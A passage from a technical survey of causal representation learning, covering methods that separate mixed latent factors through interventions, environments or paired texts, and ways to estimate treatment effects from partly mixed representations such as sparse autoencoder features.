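2. Find a difference with rank 1, meaning that it involves one weighted sum. Its target has no causes.
3. Remove the directions found so far from the remaining differences, and look for the next one whose rank has dropped to 1. Repeating this gives the causal order.
4. Use the perfect interventions to remove each factor's causes from its weighted sum, then compute the causal relations.

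If one intervention is missing, the answer may not be unique. Suppose the researchers intervene only on z_1. In a rival account, the factors are z_1 and e, neither causes the other, and the mixing matrix is [[1.4, 0.5], [1.3, 1]]. This account implies the same data as the true one, with or without an intervention on z_1. But the effect of the first factor on the second is 0.8 in the true account and 0 in the rival. Squires and colleagues prove that, with any number of factors, a missing intervention can leave more than one possible answer. If the factors were directly observable, one fewer intervention would always be enough to find the causal graph.

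Intervening only on z_2 is slightly more informative, because a difference of rank 2 shows that z_2 has a cause. But preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the mixing matrix would remain undetermined.

An imperfect intervention also leaves some mixing. If it weakens the link from 0.8 to 0.3 instead of cutting it, the weighted sum uncorrelated with z_1 is z_2 − 0.3z_1. A researcher who believed the intervention was perfect would mistake this sum for z_2.

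In simulations with five factors and ten measured variables, errors shrank as samples grew from 2,500 to 250,000 observations. A second simulation used weaker causal effects, estimated from real gene data, and samples of 1 million to 100 million observations. The real dataset was far smaller, with 90,000 lung cancer cells and 83 different mutations of one cancer gene, or roughly 1,100 cells per mutation. The method produced a causal graph from these cells, and five of its factors were associated with patients' survival. However, it is doubtful that each mutation completely takes over exactly one hidden factor, and Squires and colleagues call the output exploratory.

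### Weaker requirements

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) reviews several ways to relax these conditions. Burak Varıcı and co-workers showed that perfect interventions can separate linearly mixed factors even if each intervention affects several unknown factors. If the interventions only change the strength of causal links, each factor may stay mixed with its direct and indirect causes.

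Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, CREATOR, uses data from different environments, such as laboratories, in which the same causal links have different strengths, so it needs no targeted interventions. It requires at least as many environments as factors. In each environment, the noise terms must be independent, and at most one can be normally distributed.

CREATOR first runs ICA in each environment. Because the factors depend on one another, ICA recovers their noise terms rather than the factors themselves. A factor without causes equals its noise term up to scale, so the same weights recover it in every environment. For any other factor, the weights that isolate its noise term vary with the strength of the causal links. The algorithm therefore searches for a weighted sum that is independent of the rest of the data in every environment, removes its influence by regression, and repeats. It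 then uses matrix ranks to delete causal links that the data do not support.

A factor may still be mixed with one of its causes if that cause also directly affects everything the factor affects. This happens in the two-factor example, where z_2 affects nothing. Replacing z_2 with z_2 + cz_1 only adds c to the strength of the link from z_1 to z_2 in every environment, and the new strengths are just as plausible. A perfect intervention on z_2 would rule this out by making the strength zero.

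Chen and colleagues tested CREATOR on six language models with news stories, fairy tales and plain texts. They assumed that a story's background affects its condition and that both affect its ending. CREATOR found 15 of the 18 expected links across the six models, compared with 8 for an earlier algorithm. This is weak evidence that it separated the factors. Three factors can have at most three links, so a method that found the right order and never deleted a link would have scored 18. Even with a perfect result, the condition could still be mixed with the background, and the ending with both.

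Real measurements also contain noise, which these identification theorems leave out. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) addresses the noise but requires more knowledge, because the researcher must know the causal graph and the targets of each intervention. In the basic version, the columns of the mixing matrix must also be perpendicular, which excludes the running example. The method alternates between estimating the factors and the mixing matrix. It estimates the factors by moving each noisy reading towards values common in the same domain, by an amount that depends on the noise.

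They tested this on the activities of 11 proteins in human immune cells, which they treated as the true factors and mixed artificially into 100 noisy measurements. The method's median error in estimating the factors was roughly half that of PCA. But a version that ignored which proteins each experiment had targeted did about as well on the factors and slightly better on the mixing matrix, so most of the gain came from removing noise, not from the interventions. The interventions probably helped little because the experiments targeted only 6 of the 11 proteins, an explanation Wu and colleagues also suggest.

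### Pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts

Language model researchers can rarely change one concept alone, but they can easily collect pairs of texts that differ in some ways and not in others. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs without labels. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share the shape and the object.

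A sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between the two texts' activations as its input. If the activations are linear in the concepts, everything the two texts share cancels. The autoencoder therefore needs to represent only the concepts that vary within pairs, whereas an ordinary SAE has to represent every concept in a text. Its encoder turns the difference into a list of concept changes, and its decoder rebuilds the difference from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero changes. In practice, it limits the sum of their absolute values instead, which is easier to optimise.

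Without the limit, the result is correct only up to an invertible matrix. The limit removes the mixing for the same reason as in sparse multi-task learning, with pairs of texts in place of tasks. If the components were mixed, two texts that differ in one concept would differ in several components.

The theorem requires the number of components to equal the number of varying concepts, and the limit to equal the true average number of changes. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together vary all the others, which is the same kind of variety the tasks needed. The concepts can be correlated, and every pair can differ in all but one of them.

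But the method cannot separate two concepts that always change together. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If every pair that differs in one also differs in the other, the learned components reflect neither separately. More pairs of the same kind would not help, because the two concepts would still change together.

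This matters because Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing prompts at random. Two random texts may agree on a rare concept, such as a mention of frames, because both lack it. But they will seldom have exactly the same sentiment or formality, so a graded concept may never meet the theorem's requirement that it stay fixed.

The experiments used the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The table compares the new method's MCC on Gemma with that of GemmaScope, a public collection of large SAEs, and that of probes trained on the concept labels.

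| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthful and untruthful answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large for correlated concepts, as the theorem predicts, and small for truthfulness and refusal. The best scores are close to the 0.894 of the running example, so substantial leaks are still possible. These networks had as many components as the layer has dimensions, far more than the theorem allows.

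To test steering, Joshi and colleagues learned an English-to-French direction from words for occupations and applied it to words for household objects, where it matched the true change in activations better than directions from ordinary SAEs did. In a test on written text, steering towards female pronouns took effect at a lower strength than with GemmaScope. That test measured only the intended effect, and the sparse shift features that Mueller and co-workers steered had large side effects, as described earlier.

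### Removing the parts of a treatment that have no effect

Sometimes the treatment is a text or an image, and only part of it affects the outcome. Corcoll, Vlontzos and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive representations of high-dimensional, structured treatments*, give the example of a product review whose tone affects sales but whose style does not. How much the reviewer likes the company influences the tone, the style and the sales, so it is a confounder. They argue that using the whole text as the treatment can bias the estimate even if the researcher observes and controls for the confounder.

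Suppose sales equal 2 × tone + 2 × liking, and style always equals liking. The formula 2 × tone + style + liking then predicts sales just as well. But it implies that raising style alone by one unit would raise sales by one, when the true effect is zero.

This example, a simplified version of the one in their proof, works only if style follows the confounder exactly. If style also varies for other reasons, a correctly specified regression gives it a weight of zero once there is enough data. The bias from using the whole text then comes from limited data and imperfect models. But if the treatment is a single component that mixes tone and style, more data cannot remove the bias. In the running example, this bias makes the slope for ẑ_1 1.6 instead of 2.

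Corcoll and colleagues remove the irrelevant part by comparing chosen pairs of treatments:

- A positive pair has the same confounders and the same outcome but different texts. Training gives the two texts similar representations.
- A negative pair has the same confounders but different outcomes. Training pushes the two representations apart.

In the running example, two inputs with the same y must have the same z_1, so their components differ by a multiple of (0.5, 1). Up to scaling, the only weighted sum that is equal within every such pair is 1.333ẑ_1 − 0.667ẑ_2, which is z_1. We can therefore identify from the pairs that (0.5, 1) is the column of L to ignore. This works only if style varies among cases with the same confounders, so the method cannot help in the extreme case where style equals liking.

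Under the theorem's conditions, the learned representation is an invertible function of all the causal parts together. It could therefore still mix tone with strength of argument, so the method is unsuitable for estimating their separate effects. The theorem also assumes that the outcome has no noise and that the outcome and the confounders determine the causal parts. With noise, two reviews with different tones can have the same sales by chance. With a single outcome, a friendly review with weak arguments can lead to the same sales as a colder one with strong arguments.

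The experiments changed only the non-causal part of a treatment, so the true effect was zero, and measured the error in the predicted effect. In simulated data, adding the contrastive training reduced this error from 0.07 to 0.01, with little change in predictive accuracy. The error fell from 0.12 to 0.06 for molecules and from 7.42 to 1.47 for ratings of coats. The non-causal part of the coat data was artificial. A model that ignored the treatment would also have an error of zero, so a low error does not show that the model estimated the effects of the causal parts correctly.

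### The data each method needs

| Method | Data | Main conditions | What can stay mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change for each factor | One separate change of every factor | The other factors do not respond | Nothing |
| Squires and colleagues | An untouched sample and one perfect intervention per factor | Linear causal relations | Nothing |
| Chen and colleagues | At least as many environments as factors | Non-normal noise, and causal links of varying strength | A factor and some of its causes |
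| Wu and colleagues | Samples from several domains | Known causal graph and targets | Not the subject of the paper, which studies accuracy |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Unlabelled pairs that differ in some concepts | Each concept stays fixed in some pairs while the others vary | Concepts that always change together |
| Corcoll and colleagues | Treatments, confounders and outcomes | An outcome without noise that reveals the causal parts | All the causal parts with one another |

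For a few named concepts, separate edits are simplest because they require only averages. The sparse shift autoencoder is more useful when nobody has a list of the concepts.

### When the changes are not separate

An intervention that touches a second factor can do its damage in an unexpected place. Suppose the intervention on z_1 is clean, but the one meant for z_2 also raises z_1 by 0.5. The two measured changes are (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.25). Using them as the columns of L gives the components

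z_1 − 0.5z_2
z_2.

The leak is in the first component, even though the second intervention was the faulty one, and the second component is correct. Regressing y on both components gives coefficients of 2 and 1, so z_2 appears to affect the outcome. The coefficient of 1 is the effect of the second intervention as performed, not the effect of z_2. It is still useful if the researcher plans to repeat that intervention.

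One can check whether an intervention affects only one factor by changing that factor in two different ways. If the two changes move the components in different directions, at least one of them also affects another factor. For unpaired samples, Squires and colleagues propose checking that every difference between inverse covariances has a rank of at most 2. In simulations with 2,500 observations, this distinguished single-target from two-target interventions much better than guessing. It fails when the factors have no causal links, because an intervention on two such factors also gives a rank of 2.

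Pairs written by a language model carry the same risk. A model asked to make a comment more polite may also make it longer. Random extra changes average out over many pairs, but a consistent increase in length does not. A sparse shift autoencoder also has trouble separating politeness from length in such pairs. Suppose length sometimes changes alone, but politeness never changes without length. A representation with the components "length plus some politeness" and "politeness" is then as sparse as the correct one. Its second component measures politeness correctly, but steering with it also changes the length. Researchers should therefore score both texts of each pair on other concepts and add pairs that change politeness at a fixed length.

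A factor that nobody thought to vary causes more problems for measurement than for steering. If a researcher changes only z_1 in the running example, they learn the first column of L, which is all they need to steer z_1. But to measure z_1 without also responding to z_2, they need weights that depend on the second column. Without that column, they cannot rule out the weights (1, 0), which also give a reading that rises by 1 when z_1 does.

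The same problem arises when someone applies the encoder of a sparse shift autoencoder to new data. A concept that never varied within the training pairs cancelled out of every difference, so the encoder was not trained to ignore it. If a treatment changes that concept, the encoder's output may show a change in a different concept. When the mixing is linear and there is little noise, the rank of the components' covariance matrix equals the number of factors that vary in the data. If that rank is higher than the number of factors that have their own intervention, at least one factor still needs one.

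## Estimating effects when some mixing remains

Factors rarely separate completely in practice, but some questions can be answered without complete separation. With partly mixed components, a researcher can still look for what a treatment changed, control for confounding, or predict the effect of a new action. Each task has its own estimator and checks. Estimating the size of one named factor's effect is harder because it requires direct labels of that factor.

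### Finding what a treatment changed

In some trials, nobody knows in advance which outcomes the treatment affects. Biologists who film treated and untreated ants, for example, must decide which behaviours to label, and tend to choose the ones that earlier studies found important. Mencattini and colleagues propose training an SAE on the recordings and testing all its features for a difference between the two arms, but leakage makes the simple version of this test fail.

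Suppose the treatment affects r outcomes and the SAE has m features. Let v_kj be the average change in feature j when outcome k switches from absent to present. The leakage set contains every feature j for which |v_kj| is at least a small threshold ε for some affected outcome k. If each affected outcome changed only one feature, and no two changed the same one, the set would have r members. With leakage, it can include a large share of the m features.

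A large enough trial finds the whole set. If the treatment changes feature j by τ_j, the feature's t-statistic in a trial with n participants has a mean of about

√n · τ_j / σ,

where σ/√n is the standard error. The feature counts as significant if this statistic passes a cutoff. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, raises the cutoff to roughly √(2 log m). But the cutoff does not depend on n, while the t-statistic grows with √n, so every feature with a nonzero τ_j eventually passes. Larger effects have the same result in a trial of fixed size, because the t-statistics grow in proportion to the effects and the cutoff stays where it was. The only leaking features that escape are those whose leaks cancel, as they did for ẑ_1 under the earlier treatment with τ = (1, −2). Bonferroni guards only against chance findings, which these are not.

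With 4,608 features and an error rate of 5%, the correction raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 4.40. It then takes about five times as many participants for a leak to become significant, so the problem remains in large enough studies.

Mencattini and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the treatment shifts one outcome. One feature equals the outcome, and every other feature is random noise plus 0.01 times the outcome. As the number of participants or the effect grew, all the standard tests eventually flagged every one of these barely related features. A coefficient as small as 0.01 matters only in extreme cases. If the treatment shifts the outcome by one standard deviation and there are 4,608 features, a feature with a coefficient of 0.01 typically passes the Bonferroni cutoff at about 770,000 participants, and one with a coefficient of 0.1 at about 7,800.

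### Neural Effect Search

The proposed remedy, Neural Effect Search, looks for one effect at a time.

1. Compare the treated and control averages of every feature, and keep the features that are significant after a Bonferroni correction.
2. Select the one with the largest estimated effect.
3. Split the participants into two groups at the median of the selected feature, ignoring which arm they were in.
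4. Within each group, compare the treated and control averages of every remaining feature. Average the differences across groups, weighted by group size.
5. Select the largest significant difference, split the participants on all the features selected so far, and retest. Stop when nothing is significant.

Suppose a treatment makes people wear hats, and a feature for hair changes only because it also partly picks up hats. Among people with similar values of the hat feature, the hair feature should not differ between the arms. An optional step regresses the feature being tested on the features already selected, separately in each arm, and subtracts the predicted part. In the benchmark described below, this step made the search more precise in small trials.

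Mencattini and colleagues prove that, as the trial grows, the search returns exactly one feature for each affected outcome with a probability approaching 1. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The affected outcomes change the features in linearly independent patterns.
- Each affected outcome has a main feature that responds to it more than to any other affected outcome, and the largest change in any feature always falls on a main feature.
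- Splitting on the selected features removes the effects already found, with an error of at most b. The error vanishes once the search has found every effect, and the strongest main feature stands out from the other features by more than 2b.

Nobody can test these assumptions without labels for the affected outcomes, which are unknown in this kind of trial.

The benchmark used CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 labelled photographs of faces. The simulated treatment made eyeglasses and hats more common, and each simulated participant was assigned a real photograph with the right attributes. For each attribute, Mencattini and colleagues treated as correct the one SAE feature, out of 9,216, that detected it with the highest F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The chosen features scored 0.84 for hats and 0.75 for eyeglasses.

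As the trials or the effects grew larger, every method found both correct features. The ordinary tests, with or without corrections, also returned more and more leaking features, while Neural Effect Search returned few. Keeping only the top two features from each ordinary test did not fix this, because a feature leaking the stronger effect usually ranked above the main feature for the weaker one. When the treatment had no effect, Neural Effect Search returned no features. In the smallest trials, with 30 participants, uncorrected tests could find more of the true effects but also more false ones.

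How well the search works also depends on the SAE. With a JumpReLU SAE, the best feature for hats had an F1 score of only 0.27 and did not stand out from the rest. Every method, including the search, had zero precision, although Mencattini and colleagues point out that the benchmark no longer has a clear right answer in this case.

### Splitting on something the treatment changed

Every feature that the search selects is a consequence of the treatment, and statisticians usually advise against controlling for such variables. If a selected feature is mixed, it is a collider, like the mixed control in the earlier instrument example.

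This goes wrong in the running example. Suppose the factors are normally distributed and the treatment raises z_1 by one unit, so that the components rise by (1, 0.5). The search selects ẑ_1. Because the treatment raises z_1, treated participants with the same ẑ_1 as untreated participants tend to have a lower z_2. Among participants with equal ẑ_1, ẑ_2 is therefore 0.3 lower on average in the treated arm. With enough participants and narrow groups, the search would falsely detect a second effect, although the treatment does not change z_2. Regressing ẑ_2 on ẑ_1 within each arm does not remove this error. A split at the median hides it only by coincidence, because some of the original leak remains within the two wide groups and happens to almost cancel the error.

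If ẑ_1 were exactly z_1, the difference at equal ẑ_1 would be zero, no matter how much z_1 leaked into other components. The method is therefore much less sensitive to leakage from an affected outcome into other features than to leakage into the feature it selects. In the simulation with leaks of 0.01, nothing leaked into the main feature.

Mencattini and colleagues answer the objection mainly with their third assumption, which keeps the bias too small to change which feature ranks first. They add that if another variable mixed into the selected features causes the bias, the search will later select a feature for that variable, and the bias will then disappear. In the running example that feature is ẑ_2, and selecting it ends the search but also adds a variable that the treatment did not affect to the list of effects. Their answer therefore assumes that the main features contain little of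 other variables, and a researcher should be more suspicious of each feature after the first.

### The ant trial

The test on real data used a randomised trial with 44 videos of ants in groups of three. The SAE had 4,608 features, and the search returned two. One was active mostly when the ants groomed each other. Earlier analyses with human labels had already found that the treatment affected grooming. This feature detected grooming better than any other, but its F1 score was only 0.398. The second feature detected a black mark in the background, with an F1 score of 0.568. Every video that showed the mark happened to come from the same arm of the trial, so this feature reflected a flaw in the experiment rather than an effect on the ants.

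Mencattini and colleagues ran the search without the Bonferroni correction because the trial was so small. At the usual 5% level, 4,608 independent tests would give about 230 false positives on average, so significance alone is weak evidence. The agreement with the earlier labelled analyses is much stronger evidence, though it also means the search has not yet found a real effect that biologists had missed.

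They do not present the change in the grooming feature as an estimate of the effect on grooming. The feature's F1 score is 0.398, so it may respond to other behaviours too. They recommend using the search only to find hypotheses that experts may have overlooked. The experts should then label the behaviour and estimate the effect in the usual way.

### Controlling for confounding with every component

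When the representation is used only to control for confounding, the researcher should start by adjusting for all its components, since invertible mixing doesn't change that adjustment. This assumes that the representation contains nothing that should be left out of the adjustment, and such content is easy to overlook.

The first is the treatment itself. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (2026) considers treatments that are part of an image, such as an attribute of the person in an advertisement. An ordinary image encoder captures both the treatment and the confounders. A model can then predict the treatment almost perfectly from the controls, which leaves hardly any variation in treatment from which to estimate its effect. One warning sign is a negative R² when the outcome model uses the controls to predict outcomes in new data.

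Information from after the treatment can also enter through the encoder. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) points out that a pretrained encoder may have learned from texts written after the treatment, so its representation of an earlier text can include later information. Checking the dates of the input texts does not rule this out. The paper proposes, among other checks, comparing the encoder with models trained only on older text.

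Using every component of the representation can be impractical even when none contains unwanted content. With hundreds of controls and a modest sample, few treated units resemble untreated units on every control. Researchers therefore compress the representation or select part of it, but either approach can discard a confounder.

### What compression can lose

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, study networks that compress patients' characteristics before estimating how the treatment effect varies between patients. If compression gives patients with different effects the same representation, the network can estimate only their average effect, which is less specific to each patient but not biased. If the lost information also influenced who received the treatment, treated and untreated patients with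 the same representation are no longer comparable, which causes what they call representation-induced confounding bias. Dropping pure noise, or variables that affect only the treatment, causes neither problem.

Using too few components can cause this bias. So can a common training penalty that makes the representations of treated and untreated patients look alike, because it removes whatever distinguishes the two groups, including the confounders.

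The size of the loss is measurable, because the researcher still has the original characteristics. Melnychuk and colleagues compare the odds of treatment given all the characteristics with the odds given the representation alone, and find a number Γ such that

1/Γ ≤ (odds given everything) / (odds given the representation) ≤ Γ.

Suppose equal numbers of patients with treatment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 have the same representation. Their average probability is 0.65, so the odds of treatment given the representation are 1.86. The full odds are 4 and 1. Dividing these by 1.86 gives ratios of 2.15 and 0.54, so Γ is 2.15. If Γ is 1, the representation has kept everything that predicts treatment, and compression has added no confounding. If Γ is greater than 1, the method reweights the observed outcomes in the most and least favourable ways that Γ allows, which gives an upper and a lower bound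 on the effect. The bounds are wider than necessary if the lost information affected only the treatment.

To test the bounds, Melnychuk and colleagues used them to decide whom to treat. Their rule treats a patient if both bounds are above zero, withholds treatment if both are below zero, and otherwise defers the decision. In simulated data with two characteristics, a basic network with a single component made the wrong choice for 30.8% of patients. Among patients for whom the rule did not defer, the error rate was 12.9 percentage points lower. With two components, the error rate was 9.8% and the bounds lowered it by 3.7 points. Part of any gain comes from skipping difficult cases, so the gains are hard to interpret without the share of deferred patients. The bounds also failed in a few settings, and with one strongly penalised network on image data, they raised the error rate by 19 points.

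On the same image benchmark, with seven components, a strong penalty raised the basic network's error rate from 11.2% to 31.7%. On a smaller medical benchmark, however, the penalty lowered the error rate from 3.2% to 2.0%.

### Selecting sparse autoencoder features as controls

Text often contains unlabelled confounders. For example, the topic of a news article may influence both which device people read it on and whether they share it. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) uses SAE features to control for such confounders in four steps.

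1. Convert each text into an embedding with a pretrained model, and train an SAE on the embeddings. Theirs had 128 features, with 32 active per text.
2. Select a few features that predict the treatment, using a regression that sets most weights to zero.
3. Test on separate data whether the remaining features still help to predict the treatment. If they do, relax the penalty and select more.
4. Estimate the effect by matching treated texts with untreated ones that have similar features, or by double machine learning, another name for debiased machine learning.

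If the third step succeeds, the selected features carry as much information about treatment as the full set, so selecting them should add no confounding. But the test cannot detect a confounder that none of the 128 features captures.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on about 18,000 newsgroup posts and 62,000 European Union legal texts. They simulated treatments and outcomes for these texts, using the topic labels as hidden confounders and setting the true effect to 2. The table gives the average bias over 100 simulations.

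| Hidden confounder | No adjustment | Topic model, matching | Embeddings, double machine learning | All SAE features, matching | Selected SAE features, matching | All SAE features, double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about computers or not | 0.153 | 0.115 | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| Posts about religion or not | 0.087 | 0.047 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Three topics | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0.191 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
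| Five overlapping legal topics | 0.286 | 0.034 | 0.291 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.132 |

Adjusting for the embeddings did worse than not adjusting, although the SAE features are computed from the embeddings and so cannot contain more information. This is probably because the simple regressions used for adjustment could not extract the confounder from the embeddings. A representation must therefore keep the confounder in a form that the estimator can use.

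Matching on all the SAE features looks best partly because it used so little data. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 91–95% of simulations, but it kept only 0.25–0.40% of the treated texts (a few dozen for the newsgroup posts), which made the intervals wide. Selection kept more texts (15% for the computer posts and 82% for the religion posts), but its narrower intervals contained the true effect in only 65% and 70% of simulations, respectively. For the religion posts, selection also raised the bias from 0.006 to 0.039.

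In every simulation, the intervals from double machine learning excluded the true effect. A bias of 0.03 is small compared with an effect of 2, but the intervals were too narrow to include the true value. The larger bias for the legal texts may be due to combinations of topics with too few treated or untreated texts to compare.

If the method selects nearly every feature, the SAE is probably too small, as happened with 32 features and several topics. If the selected features are unrelated to any plausible confounder, something has gone wrong. In the posts about religion, by contrast, one frequently selected feature responded to Bible references. The number of selected features is unstable, ranging from 22 to 109 of 128 with three topics, probably because many features encode the same topic.

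### Bounding the bias that remains

In most real applications, nobody can check the adjusted estimate against the truth. *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* gives a formula for the bias from using a representation in place of the original data. Let g be the best prediction of the outcome from the treatment and controls, and α the representer, which supplies the weights on the observations. Stars mark the versions that use the original data, and the others use the representation:

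true effect − estimated effect = E[(g\* − g)(α\* − α)].

The bias is therefore at most the typical size of the first error times that of the second. In the earlier example with ẑ_1 as the only control, the two sizes are 0.82 and 0.41 if all the variables are normally distributed. Their product is 0.33, which equals the bias found before. The bias reaches this bound because both errors come from the same missing part of z_1.

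A representation tuned only to predict the outcome makes the first error small and ignores the second. The paper recommends tuning for both, and describes three ways to do so without invalidating the confidence interval:

- Fix the set of possible representations in advance, and tune separately for the outcome and the weights within each training split.
- Tune one representation for both goals in each split. The interval is then for the average of the effects that these representations define.
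- Use part of the sample to choose one representation for the outcome and another for the weights, then estimate the effect on the rest of the sample with both as controls.

The last option allows any tuning procedure, but it leaves less data for the estimate.

The paper's application estimates how price affects demand for clothing and shoes on Amazon, using 186,335 weekly price changes for 7,725 products. The controls are representations of the product text, images and listed attributes, in seven combinations. The estimates ranged only from −1.14 to −1.17, so a 1% higher price lowered a demand index based on sales rank by about 1.1–1.2%. This agreement is reassuring, but all seven combinations could omit the same confounder, such as a temporary promotion.

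The researchers therefore calculated how strong the missing information would have to be to change their conclusion that demand is elastic, meaning that sales fall by a larger percentage than the price rises. It would have to account for 13.2% of the unexplained variation in demand and 13.2% of the mean square of the ideal weights, with both errors perfectly aligned. In one tuned model, the images and attributes accounted for only 0.17% and 1.8%. The researchers could not make this comparison for two of the three main models because the weights fitted better without the images and attributes. The comparison also assumes that the missing information resembles the removed information, which is a matter of judgement.

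### Predicting the effect of a new action

Some effects do not depend on the mixing matrix, because the estimator uses the whole representation and estimates the effect of an action in the world rather than of a component. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) considers actions outside the range already tried, such as a higher dose of a drug. Regressing the outcome on the dose doesn't determine the effect of the higher dose, because many curves agree on the tested doses and differ beyond them.

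In their model, an action A shifts the factors linearly, and the factors determine the outcome through an unknown and possibly nonlinear function:

z = MA + V
y = ℓ(z) + U.

V is the part of the factors' variation that the action does not cause, and U is noise in the outcome. U and V may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounding. The researcher observes the action, the outcome and measurements from which an encoder has recovered the factors up to an affine map, ẑ = Lz + c. The researcher can then estimate the effect of a new action in three steps.

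1. Regress the components on the action, and keep the residuals.
2. Predict the outcome as the sum of one function of the components and another function of the residuals. The second function absorbs the hidden confounding.
3. For the new action, use the first regression to predict where each unit's components would move, add the unit's own residual, and apply the first function from step 2. Average over the units and adjust the constant so that the predictions match the average outcome in the training data.

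L and c drop out because the function fitted in step 2 can include their inverse. In the running example, an action that raises z_1 by 1 and z_2 by 2 raises the components by 2 and 2.5. The predicted change in y is 2.667 × 2 − 1.333 × 2.5 = 2, which is correct. This calculation doesn't require knowing how much of each factor each component contains.

Extrapolation works because V varies without limit, so some units already have, by chance, the factor values that the new action would usually produce. Their outcomes indicate what to expect from that action. If such units are rare, the estimate will be poor. In the simulations, accuracy improved as the range of tested actions widened.

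The linear effect of the action also helps to find the representation. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that an encoder recovers the factors up to an affine map if it is invertible and its average output is linear in the action. The proof assumes smoothness conditions and at least as many independent actions as factors. They train an autoencoder with a penalty on departures from linearity. With 2, 4 or 10 factors and test actions up to three times as large as in training, the autoencoder's predictions were far better than those of a neural network that used only the action, and about as good as predictions from the true factors. All the data were simulated according to the model, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when the effect of the action is only roughly linear.

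The same reasoning applies when the treatment is itself a text or an image. For example, a platform might want to estimate the effect of showing a different mix of product descriptions. The bias formula in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* implies that an estimate from the full representation is correct if the representation keeps either everything that matters for the response or everything that the new mix changes. Invertible mixing of the features does not affect whether either condition holds.

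### Measuring the effect on one named factor

None of these methods gives the effect on politeness or grooming in meaningful units, because the scale is unknown and some mixing may remain. Estimating the effect in those units requires measuring politeness or grooming directly.

A researcher can remove the bias with a few labels collected at random in both arms. The researcher treats the component as a prediction of the factor and computes its treated–control difference in the full sample, then computes the treated–control difference in the error (true value minus prediction) in the labelled sample. The sum of the two differences is an unbiased estimate of the effect, however mixed the component is.

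The earlier treatment raised only z_1 but appeared to raise z_2 by 0.5. The error z_2 − ẑ_2 equals −0.5z_1, so its treated–control difference is −0.5. Adding this to the apparent effect gives 0, the correct effect on z_2. The error has a quarter of the variance of z_2, so if unlabelled participants are plentiful, this method needs about a quarter as many labels to match the precision of using labels alone.

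Labels from one arm are not enough to correct the effect estimate. In the untreated arm, the best linear prediction of z_2 from ẑ_2 is 0.8ẑ_2. A researcher who applied this correction to both arms would report an effect of 0.4, when the true effect is 0.

When labels are impossible to get, other measurements can sometimes replace them. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) study reports of disaster losses that may be systematically wrong in some places. They use proxies, such as sensor readings, that depend on the true damage but not on how officials report it. One model learns the damage from the proxies, and a second learns a score for biased reporting from the variation in the reports that the damage does not explain. Comparing places with similar damage but high and low scores gives the size of the bias in the units of the original reports.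 The score has no fixed direction, so the method also requires knowing whether biased reports are too high or too low. The method therefore replaces labels with assumptions about the proxies and the direction of the bias. For their real disaster data, the researchers do not assume a constant bias or a known direction.

### From question to estimator

The choice starts with the quantity the study needs, before anyone looks at individual components.

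| What the researcher wants | What to do | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for what a treatment changed | Run Neural Effect Search, then label the candidates in new data | Each affected outcome has a clean main feature |
| The effect of a treatment, with confounders in a text or image | Control for all the components | The representation keeps the confounders and contains neither the treatment nor its consequences |
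| The same, with too few comparable units | Compress or select, then bound the bias | The lost information is no stronger than the bound allows |
| The effect of an untried action | Extrapolate from the whole representation | The action shifts the factors linearly, and the factors vary widely for other reasons |
| The effect of a treatment on one named factor | Correct the component with random labels from both arms | The labels are accurate |
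| The effect of one named factor on an outcome | Measure the factor directly, and control for its confounders | The controls leave out the factor itself and its consequences |

If the last two rows apply and the researcher can't get labels, they should either switch to a question they can answer using the whole representation or report the result as an effect involving an unidentified mixture of features.

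A study that uses partly mixed components should report:

1. the exact quantity it estimates, including which action or factor would change;
2. which components it used, and whether it chose them on the same data as the estimate;
3. the number of features tested, the correction for multiple tests, and the order in which a search selected them;
4. the share of treated units that had comparable untreated units, and how well the controls predict both treatment and outcome in new data;
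5. the estimates from the full and the reduced representation side by side, with a bound on the bias from what was discarded;
6. the range of actions in the data and how far beyond it any prediction goes;
7. the number of labels in each arm, and how much they changed the estimate;
8. how much the result varies when the SAE or encoder is retrained with another random seed.
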